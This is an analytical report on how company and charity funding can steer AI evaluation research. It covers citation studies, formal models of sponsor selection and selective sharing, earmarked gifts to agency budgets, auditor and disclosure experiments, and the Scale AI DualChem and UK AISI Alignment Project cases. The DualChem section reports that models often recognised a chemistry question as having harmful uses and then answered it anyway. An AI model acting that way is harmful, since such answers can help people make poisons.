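Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. About 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 had industry funding, 51% had public or nonprofit funding, and the rest listed none. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are probably too low, since authors sometimes forget to name funders, and companies also provide computing power, data and access to models.

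Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. This may be because companies choose to fund strong researchers. Gnewuch and Ruas treat a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

The paper's evidence on steering is weaker than its emphasis on "insularity" suggests. Industry-funded papers cited each other somewhat more than other papers cited them, but papers with public, nonprofit or no funding favoured their own group even more. Industry-funded papers also drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded ones. On this measure, any narrowing of AI research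 by company money in those years was small. But the measure uses broad categories such as computer vision, so it would miss a shift from one safety question to another.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. But the companies' safety work concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, while research on ethics and bias was mostly academic.

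They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people use a model. The table shows their counts, with each paper divided among its authors' institutions, and the resulting rate per 1,000 generative AI papers.

| Topic | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
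| Finance | 36 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only about 4% of the companies' papers addressed these risks, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect them. The universities' rate was also low, at 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Universities may have neglected the same risks because they lacked data on how people use the models, as Strauss and colleagues also argue.

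Companies wrote about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate, but about accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, whereas research on misinformation mainly gives a company bad publicity. Companies and universities wrote about persuasion and flattery at almost the same rate, though one might expect companies to be reluctant to study these topics too. The numbers are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

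This study compares authors by employer rather than by funder. An OpenAI employee is much closer to the company's interests than a government tester whose project OpenAI has helped to fund through a foundation. Beliefs may matter as well as profits, since Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the companies' focus to a long-standing concern with existential risk. Their study, which received funding from three charitable foundations, recommends more research of the kind they do. That is no reason to dismiss it, but neither their dataset nor the medical studies could show whether a charity had influenced the choice of question.

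If companies' donations followed the pattern of their own research, a NIST foundation would raise money more easily for tests of whether models invent facts than for tests of whether they spread misinformation. But companies might also fund work they can't do credibly themselves. A government test showing that a company's model resists spreading falsehoods could be more useful to the company than another paper by its own staff.

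## Formal models of how funding steers a field

Statistical studies can show that sponsored research differs from other research, but they rarely show how the difference arose. A formal model starts with assumptions about how scientists behave, for instance that none of them lies or cares who pays. The modeller then adds a sponsor and works out what changes. If the field still drifts towards the sponsor's view, corruption can't be the cause, because the model contains none. But a model can't show how often this happens in real life.

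### Selection by industry

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) based their model on a medical disaster. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, and some cardiologists in the 1970s thought drugs to suppress the irregular beats would prevent the attacks. A cautious group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

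Drug companies funded the second group. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took their money, but the money helped researchers like him publish prolifically, write textbooks and sit on the FDA's advisory panels. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

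In the model, 20 scientists compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without treatment and 45% of the time on the drug, so the drug is harmful. But the scientists measure success in different ways, so scientist *i* sees the drug succeed at their own rate *pᵢ*, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on the true rate, *p* = 45%. Each round, every scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they think is better. They then revise their beliefs based on their own and their colleagues' results, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

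The field also has turnover. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves and a newcomer arrives, who copies the method of someone already there. Productive scientists train more people, so the chance of copying scientist *k* is *k*'s share of all the trials:

P(newcomer copies *k*) = *Eₖ* / Σ*Eₙ*

Here *Eₖ* is the number of trials that *k* runs per round, and the sum covers everyone except the newcomer.

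The sponsor's only power is to pay for extra trials. It funds scientist *i* if *pᵢ* > *p* + *T*. Holman and Bruner set the threshold *T* at three percentage points in their main simulations, so the sponsor funds anyone whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. Each funded scientist can then run *F* more trials per round.

Suppose the scientists' rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. About 27% of them would qualify for funding, or five of the 19 whom a newcomer might copy. If everyone runs 75 trials, the newcomer has a 26% chance of copying one of those five. If the five each ran 100 extra trials, they would run 875 of the 1,925 trials, and the chance would rise to 45%. A newcomer who copied one of them would qualify for funding too, so the advantage would grow with each generation.

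In the simulations, even modest funding made the scientists much less likely to agree that no treatment was better, although none of them changed a method or belief because of the money. More funding made agreement even less likely.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder to the model and found that a funder that rewarded merit made the bias worse. It supported any scientist who ran more than 75 trials a round, counting trials the sponsor had paid for. If the sponsor paid for 20 extra trials, 90% of its scientists would qualify, compared with 50% of the others. Public money helped the field reach the truth only when the funder ignored sponsored work in judging productivity. In the real case, many of the researchers funded by drug companies also held NIH grants.

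The result depends on scientists using different methods, since a sponsor has nobody to select if everyone measures success in the same way. It also assumes that newcomers copy the most productive scientists and that nobody abandons a method because it has proved misleading. The last assumption is too pessimistic over the long run, because cardiologists eventually ran the trial that showed the drugs were harmful, and several of its leaders had taken industry money.

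Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object to another assumption, that the sponsor knows in advance whose methods will suit it. In their model of 100 scientists, the sponsor has to learn this by trial and error, and half its choices are random. They expected the bias to be weaker, but the sponsor could still prevent agreement on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead the field to the opposite conclusion. A second funder that chose scientists at random made this harder for the sponsor. However, the sponsor could fund as many scientists as it liked, which few real donors can do.

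They also doubt that a public funder could ignore sponsored work, since it would have to know which work was sponsored. Random funding avoids this problem. Most proposals for random funding use a lottery among applications that have passed a quality check.

AI testing also has quick and slow methods. Testers can give a model exam questions about chemistry in an afternoon, or they can spend months watching whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help. The exam is a stand-in for the danger people care about, much as a regular heartbeat was a stand-in for survival. A developer might not know in advance which method would make its model look safer, but it could find out and then fund the testers who already used that method. Those testers would then run more tests and train more of the next generation.

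Developers can also select researchers without giving them money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies are a major source of funding and also control the data that scientists need to study them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that research with ties to industry favours some topics over others. Either selection or researchers changing topic to please a sponsor would produce this pattern.

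### Selective sharing of honest results

A sponsor can also mislead people without paying for any research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how the tobacco industry sent doctors, journalists and officials independent studies that suited its interests.

In their model, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one. They publish all their results, and in nearly all runs they come to agree that the new treatment is better. Policy makers start out sceptical, do no research themselves, and hear directly from only some of the scientists. A propagandist reads all the results and shows the policy makers only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly. Every result is genuine, and the policy makers update on all the results they see by Bayes' rule. Yet under many conditions they become nearly certain that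 the old treatment is better, while the scientists become nearly certain that the new one is.

Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. On average, a policy maker's belief in the better treatment changes each round as follows:

*B*(next round) = *Y*ₛ × *Y*ₚ × *B*(this round)

The scientists' pull, *Y*ₛ, is always above 1, and the propagandist's pull, *Y*ₚ, is always below 1. If their product is below 1, the policy maker drifts towards the false belief, and a long scientific debate makes this worse by giving the propagandist more time.

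Small studies help the propagandist most. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, the old one works 50% of the time, and each of 20 scientists tests the new one on ten patients per round. About 26% of the studies will have fewer than five successes, so the propagandist will have about five misleading results to share. Under Bayes' rule, each of these counts about three times as heavily against the new treatment as an average result counts for it. A policy maker would have to hear from 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth. If each study had 100 patients, hearing from two would be enough.

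In the model, policy makers never ask why someone is sending them these particular studies. A policy maker who suspected that the studies had been selected could give the results less weight. The propagandist also gains from repetition, because a policy maker may hear the same result from a scientist and the propagandist and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but could still mislead.

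Publishing every result would therefore only partly protect a public evaluation body. It would prevent the selective publication that seems to have biased psychiatric drug trials, but a developer could still quote only the three tests out of 20 in which its model did well. Running a few large tests instead of many small ones would give the developer fewer results to choose from.

Weatherall and colleagues point out that a sponsor could combine the two methods, first paying for more research of a favourable kind and then publicising the most favourable results. The research need not be about the sponsor's product. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The finding was correct and important, but it also let the industry blame lung cancer on something other than smoking.

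Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, modelled this steering of questions more directly. In the simulation, a quarter of 30 scientists investigated whatever they expected to be least informative. This made the scientists' beliefs less accurate, though the gap had almost closed by the end. Sharing only misleading results did more damage, roughly doubling the average error for much of the run.

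In Schöppl's model, scientists had only nine pieces of evidence to find, so the unsponsored ones eventually found whatever the sponsored ones had avoided. AI testers may not have time to fill such gaps, because developers replace their models every few months. A test that arrives a year late may be about a model that few people still use.

### An earmarked gift in an agency's budget

These models describe whole fields of research, in which many scientists choose their own work. A public evaluation body is a single organisation whose managers control its budget, so they may be able to offset a donor's preferences by spending less of the body's other money on the donor's topic.

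Consider a hypothetical agency that has *G* dollars of its own and wants to spend a share *s* of whatever it has on topic A. A donor gives it *D* dollars for A only. The agency now has *G* + *D*, and it would like *s*(*G* + *D*) to go to A. If the gift is smaller than that, the agency can top it up from its own budget and spend the rest elsewhere, exactly as it would have done if the gift had come without conditions. The earmark changes the mix only if *D* is greater than *s*(*G* + *D*), which rearranges to:

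*D* > *sG* / (1 − *s*)

If the agency has a budget of $10 million and a preferred share of 20% for topic A, the threshold is $2.5 million. When the donor gives $1 million to A, the agency wants A to receive 20% of the combined $11 million, or $2.2 million, so it cuts its own spending on A from $2 million to $1.2 million. Topic A gains $200,000 and everything else gains $800,000. But if the donor gives $5 million, A's share rises to a third even if the agency withdraws all its own money from A.

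A donor needs much less money to steer a minor topic. If the agency wanted to spend only 2% on A, the threshold would be about $204,000.

The other topics do not lose money in either case. They received $8 million before the $5 million gift and receive $10 million after it, because the agency has moved its own $2 million to them.

Governments that receive foreign aid do seem to move money in this way. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in The Lancet that for every dollar of health aid, governments shifted between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own health spending to other purposes, according to *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?* The estimate is uncertain because the data have large gaps. The hypothetical agency would shift 80 cents of each dollar up to the threshold, which is within that range.

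Lu and colleagues found the opposite when aid went to non-governmental organisations, and government health spending appeared to rise. Agency foundations often keep the money and run the project themselves, and an agency might likewise be less likely to offset a gift that never enters its accounts. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* also found that earlier estimates were biased because they did not separate aid that appears in a government's budget from aid that does not. But *Fungibility and sloppy thinking* argues that the form of the aid matters little compared with whether recipients are willing and able to move their own money.

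### What prevents the offset

Agencies often cannot move their money. The table shows how a $5 million gift for topic A would affect the same hypothetical agency under different constraints.

| Situation | Work on A ($ million) | Work on everything else ($ million) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 2.0 | 8.0 | 20% |
| Agency can move its own money freely | 5.0 | 10.0 | 33% |
| Agency must keep its own $2 million on A | 7.0 | 8.0 | 47% |
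| Donor requires the agency to match the gift | 10.0 | 5.0 | 67% |
| Agency can't hire more staff | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Congress cuts the budget by 71 cents per dollar given | 5.0 | 6.5 | 44% |

Congress may have tied the agency's own money to specific purposes, or the donor may insist that the gift add to existing spending on A. A donor might reasonably want this condition, to keep the agency from withdrawing its own support for the project. But it also stops the agency from keeping its own priorities, so even a small gift changes the mix. Research on government grants fits this part of the model. Economists call it the flypaper effect when money sticks where it lands, and *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?* concludes that where the effect still appears, constraints on the recipient explain it.

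Matching requirements have a stronger effect because they pull public money towards the donor's topic. If the agency must add a dollar for every dollar given, the threshold falls from $2.5 million to about $1.1 million. A fully matched $5 million gift would take half the agency's budget and leave the other topics with $3 million less than before. The agency could refuse such a gift, but its managers may find that hard.

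A shortage of staff can have the same effect even without conditions. Suppose the agency's $10 million pays for 50 testers at $200,000 each, ten of whom work on A, and it can't find more qualified people. The gift pays for 25 testers to work on A, so 15 have to move from other topics. The agency has more money than before but does much less work on everything else. It could spend the spare money on computing, or on higher pay if the law allowed, and in time more people might train as testers. It is unclear how quickly researchers move towards new money. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that there is little causal evidence on how funding affects the direction of research, and that most studies concern the health sciences.

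Finally, politicians may cut an agency's budget because it receives gifts. *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education* studied more than 1,000 US public colleges and universities and estimated that each dollar of private donations displaced 83 cents of state funding, or 71 cents at research universities. If Congress treated the hypothetical agency like a research university, the $5 million gift would cost it $3.55 million in public money. The agency would still be $1.45 million better off overall, but it would have about $1.5 million less for everything except A, because restricted money would have replaced money it could spend freely.

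Congress might behave quite differently from state legislatures, and the estimates for universities have themselves ranged from 45 cents in the 1960s to $1.07 in the 1980s. Congress might even give more to an agency whose donors had shown that its work was valuable. But appropriators could also make a cut without announcing it, by keeping the budget flat while costs rose, and nobody could prove that donations were the reason.

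### When a shift corrects neglect

A donor could reply that the agency's preferred share was wrong. Agencies neglect topics out of habit, because of political pressure, or because nobody on staff knows much about them. If *s* is too low, a gift that changes the mix may improve it. The CDC's hepatitis section had almost no public funding, according to its defender, and a drug company's money helped it promote testing that patients needed.

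The reply is sound, but in the model it holds only for gifts within a certain range. If the hypothetical agency ought to spend 40% on A instead of 20%, a gift below $2.5 million would correct nothing, because the agency can protect its priorities from donors even when those priorities are wrong. A $5 million gift would bring the share to 33%, and about $6.7 million would bring it to 40%. But $20 million would bring it to 67%, which is further from 40% than the original 20% was.

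A donor who would profit from more work on a topic is a poor judge of whether that topic is neglected. A developer might sincerely believe that the government does too little testing for biological weapons and too much for misinformation, while also expecting its own model to do better on the biological weapons tests. If scientists with no stake in the answer agreed with the developer, the gift would be worth taking whatever the motive. If they disagreed, the agency would have only the developer's word that the topic was neglected.

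Gifts will also not help with a risk that interests neither the agency nor any donor. If testers are scarce, gifts for other topics will draw testers away from that risk and further reduce the work on it.

The budget model assumes that the agency sets its priorities before it hears from donors. The alcohol institute's staff instead planned a trial they thought drinks companies would pay for. Managers who choose priorities with donors in mind have no reason to offset a gift. Their spending would match their stated priorities, so an outsider who compared the two would find nothing wrong.

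## Experiments on paid auditors and on disclosure

People who worry about who funds a tester usually propose one of two remedies. One is to change what the tester gains from a favourable report, for instance by having someone else choose and pay the tester. The other is to keep the funding as it is and tell readers where it came from. Researchers have tested both in randomised experiments, which, unlike the formal models, can show whether a safeguard changes what people do.

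### The Gujarat pollution audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 small and medium-sized plants around the state's two largest cities.

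The old system had strict formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

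The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant;
- staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
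- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest.

Even though only one visit in five was checked again, an auditor who invented the readings for ten visits would have had about a 90% chance of a repeat check on at least one.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported levels just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, for 73% of plants, while the colleges found such levels at 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

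The new rules cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

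The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. This is a large drop, because for one common measure of water pollution a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit. The drop came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, since capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

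### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The plants could no longer hire a friendlier auditor, and the auditors earned nearly twice the usual fee and faced a real chance of getting caught.

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts of the reform separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor paid from a central pool still has a reason to please the plant in order to keep the work. If nobody checks an assigned auditor's work, the auditor can save money by inventing readings or take a bribe from the plant.

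Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the first year, before the bonus for accuracy existed, so the other three parts of the rules together had some effect. Reported pollution at the plants they audited jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This is indirect evidence that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

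Extra pay alone probably did little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. This is some evidence that the source of payment matters in itself, but the comparison was not a randomized experiment.

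The researchers raised the money for the central pool in the Gujarat trial, so the plants contributed nothing. A pool funded by AI companies could stop one company from rewarding or punishing a particular tester, but the testers as a group would still depend on the industry. The trial does not show whether auditors would report honestly under that arrangement.

### Disclosure and the adviser

Disclosure is much cheaper than reorganising a market, but it leaves the tester's incentives as they were. It may even make the tester's behaviour worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports such an effect in an experiment with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details.

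The 147 students in the experiment were either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds, guessed how much money it held, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, a note under the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid. The jars held $18.16 on average.

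| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers suggested values $3.32 higher than they privately believed when their conflict was undisclosed, and $7.10 higher when it was disclosed. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice after disclosure and exaggerated more to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect Cain and colleagues call moral licensing. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

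The evidence that disclosure changed the advice is stronger than the evidence that it hurt the estimators, whose fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Estimators also tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice could bring their estimates closer to the true value. With disclosure, their average estimate was almost exactly right, but they earned less because individual guesses were further off in both directions.

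The same researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses with much better information. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when it was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Sunita Sah repeated this work in 2019, and FORRT's replication database lists the attempt as successful in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients of the advice less accurate.

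These advisers could not refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can. They first ran a similar experiment in which people estimated the number of filled dots in a grid, and disclosure backfired again, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. They then let a new group of advisers choose between payment schemes with and without a conflict. 63% chose the conflict when it would stay hidden, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. The people they advised were correct 14% of the time without disclosure and 35% of the time with it. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 39% took a hidden conflict and 16% took one they had to disclose.

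Disclosure can therefore work by discouraging people from taking the money. An agency foundation can turn down a gift that would look bad in its annual report, much as FNIH turned down the opioid makers' money. An agency that has no other way to pay for a project is more like the advisers who could not refuse. If its staff also believe that naming the donor has dealt with the conflict, they may become less careful.

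The coin experiment probably exaggerates this danger for a public evaluation body. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) points out that the advisers in the experiment were under no other pressure to be honest. A government testing centre, by contrast, could lose its credibility if it published inflated scores, and other testers might catch it. *The Limits of Transparency* (2011), by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, who had found these perverse effects, cites work suggesting that disclosure helps more when people can punish biased advisers. It still warns against letting disclosure replace efforts to remove the conflicts.

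### Disclosure and the reader

A doctor reading about a drug trial is more like someone reading a report on an AI model, since neither usually meets the people who did the work. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) approached 503 American internists, 269 of whom judged short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour (low, medium or high). They also varied whether the summary named no funder, NIH, or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

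The doctors recognised which trials had better methods and trusted them more. But they rated company-funded trials as less rigorous, had less confidence in the results, and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports that the doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials when a company had paid for them, and that Kesselheim and colleagues argued that rigour should matter more than funding.

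The doctors' caution may have been reasonable, since Oostrom found selective publication among trials of psychiatric drugs. Discounting every company-funded trial is unfair to some honest ones, but readers can't detect selective publication by looking only at a trial's methods.

It is less certain that doctors behave this way in their ordinary reading. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary defending the doctors, notes that they knew the trials were invented and knew the study was about funding. Two later experiments with a concealed purpose found no clear effect.

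In the first, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, removed the drug names from summaries of 75 real company-funded trials. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one summary, which disclosed the funder, the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest, or neither. Compared with doctors told neither, confidence in the conclusion was 0.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, among those told only the funder, and 0.4 points lower among those told both. Both differences could easily have been due to chance, but the study was designed to detect only large effects, and its results don't rule out that disclosing both lowers confidence by more than a point.

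In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial. Those who saw that a company had funded it rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, compared with 4.76 among those who saw no funder. Yet they strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, with an average score of 8.0 out of 10. They reacted more to the findings, rating the trial 0.8 points less credible when the new drug did well. They seem to have distrusted positive results in general, regardless of who had paid for the trial.

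Patients may worry even less. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey about cancer trials in which more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Knowing about a conflict can also make bad advice harder to refuse in person. In one of their own experiments, people chose between two dice games after an adviser who stood to gain recommended the worse one. The share who followed the recommendation rose from 52% to 81% when the adviser disclosed the conflict, partly because refusing felt like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when people chose in private, so it should matter less in a published report than when an official discusses test results with a developer in person.

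Disclosure worked better when people could compare advice from someone with a conflict of interest with advice from someone without one. The comparison helped only when both pieces of advice arrived together, with clear labels, and the biased advice was obviously biased. A public evaluation body could imitate this by publishing a donor-funded test of a model beside a test of the same model by a team without donor funding.

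None of this would tell readers much about steering. If a report names the developer that paid for a set of tests, readers may trust the scores less, even if the scores are correct, but they still won't know what the testers dropped to make room for those tests. To learn that, they would need the testing body to publish the projects it considered but did not carry out, and its reasons.

### When there is no right answer to check

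A second team can check an auditor's reading of the particles from a plant's chimney by measuring them again a few days later. The regulator in Gujarat had also set the list of pollutants, the limits and the methods in advance, so an auditor could lie about a number but could not choose what to measure.

Some AI test results can also be checked by repeating the test. If testers report that a model answered 40% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, another team can give the same questions to the same version of the model. The two scores may differ a little by chance or because the teams set up the test differently, but a large gap would need explaining. Repeat checks and pay for accuracy might therefore reduce result bias in AI testing, as they seem to have done in Gujarat.

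These measures would not help decide which risks to test. If Gujarat's list of pollutants had left out a poisonous metal, the regulator would have learned nothing about it from the audits, even if the auditors were honest and the colleges confirmed every reading. Similarly, a second team can confirm a score on a biology test without showing whether the money would have been better spent on testing for persuasion or cyberattacks. That depends on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much we would learn from another test. Informed people disagree about all three, so there is no agreed answer on which to base a bonus for accuracy.

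The Gujarat regulator also had powers that NIST lacks. It could make a plant use an assigned auditor and could close plants that submitted no audit, yet about 30% of plants submitted none each year. A developer that disliked its NIST-assigned tester might stop cooperating. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other industries or last beyond two years, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with the auditors.

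Researchers could still test for steering without knowing which questions are best. They could ask an agency's scientists to rank the tests they most want to run, and tell a randomly chosen half beforehand which topics have willing donors. If that half ranked those topics higher than the other half did, the prospect of money would have changed their priorities, for better or worse.

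## What is observed where donors and companies fund AI evaluation

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like that at an AI testing centre. But companies and charities already help pay for some AI evaluation, and a few of these arrangements are public enough to examine. The useful facts about each are who paid, who chose the question, who saw the test in advance, and who published what.

### Scale AI and the government's chemistry test

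Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data and tests for AI models, signed a CRADA with the government's testing centre in February 2025. The first product, released in October 2026, was DualChem, the set of 600 chemistry questions mentioned earlier. Scale has run about 30 models on it. Chemists wrote the questions so that the same answer could help either a graduate student or someone making a poison.

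Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, reported in *Introducing DualChem* (2026) that the models answered about half the questions correctly on average and that the best reached about 67%. The models often identified a question as having harmful uses and then answered it anyway. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help. That is a large gain, although chemistry graduates are not the novices Sehwag described to FedScoop. With help, the graduates scored no better than the average model did alone. If the questions were the same, this suggests that the graduates added little to the model's answers.

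Scale has not said who paid. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not give its partner money, so Scale probably paid most of the cost itself.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company asked which area of national security to start with, and that officials picked chemistry. Officials and other government experts also advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories. If this account is right, Scale did not steer the centre towards chemistry, but it did limit the choice to national security topics. That would have excluded tests of whether chatbots mislead voters or give bad medical advice.

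Scale has a commercial interest in pleasing the centre, because a company that builds the first test for free is well placed to sell later ones. Fenkell said Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any domain the government cared about. The usual worry about donations is the reverse, that the recipient will want to please the donor.

Scale's ownership is a more serious problem. In June 2025, four months after Scale signed the agreement, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. The shares carry no votes, so Meta can't simply give Scale orders. Still, a company nearly half owned by one AI developer is helping the government build tests for all of them. Scale has also sold data to several developers and to the Defense Department. No evidence suggests that these ties changed DualChem, and its finding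 that models answer questions they identify as risky makes no developer look good. But a check for conflicts of interest when the agreement was signed would not have found the largest one, because Meta had not yet bought its stake.

Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, which Fenkell gave as a condition for trusting the results. The reason is good, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test to check for result bias unless Scale or the centre lets them. Outsiders also have to trust Scale not to share the questions with developers, even though it works for them.

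NIST has a looser arrangement with many more companies. Its AI consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with universities and campaign groups. Members sign cooperative research and development agreements and contribute expertise, data or products. The first working groups covered subjects such as testing capabilities, managing the risks of generative AI and labelling synthetic content. These subjects closely followed the tasks that President Biden's executive order had given NIST, so the companies do not seem to have chosen them. But the companies supplied much of the expertise, so they could influence how NIST approached the subjects.

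### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has taken money from companies and charities more openly. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. It started with more than £15 million from backers including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and the charity Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. Microsoft joined at the same time as OpenAI.

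More than 800 teams applied. UK AISI shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60. When OpenAI announced its gift, it said the money did not influence the selection process and would only allow more of the already vetted projects to be funded.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the call for applications, set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and scheduled decisions for November. The UK government announced OpenAI's contribution and the grants on 20 February 2026. OpenAI may have been in talks with the institute months earlier, but applicants wrote their proposals without knowing that it would pay for any of them. Its money would cover 12 projects at the average grant of about £450,000. If the institute used the money to fund projects further down an existing ranking, OpenAI increased the number of grants but had no say in which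 projects received them.
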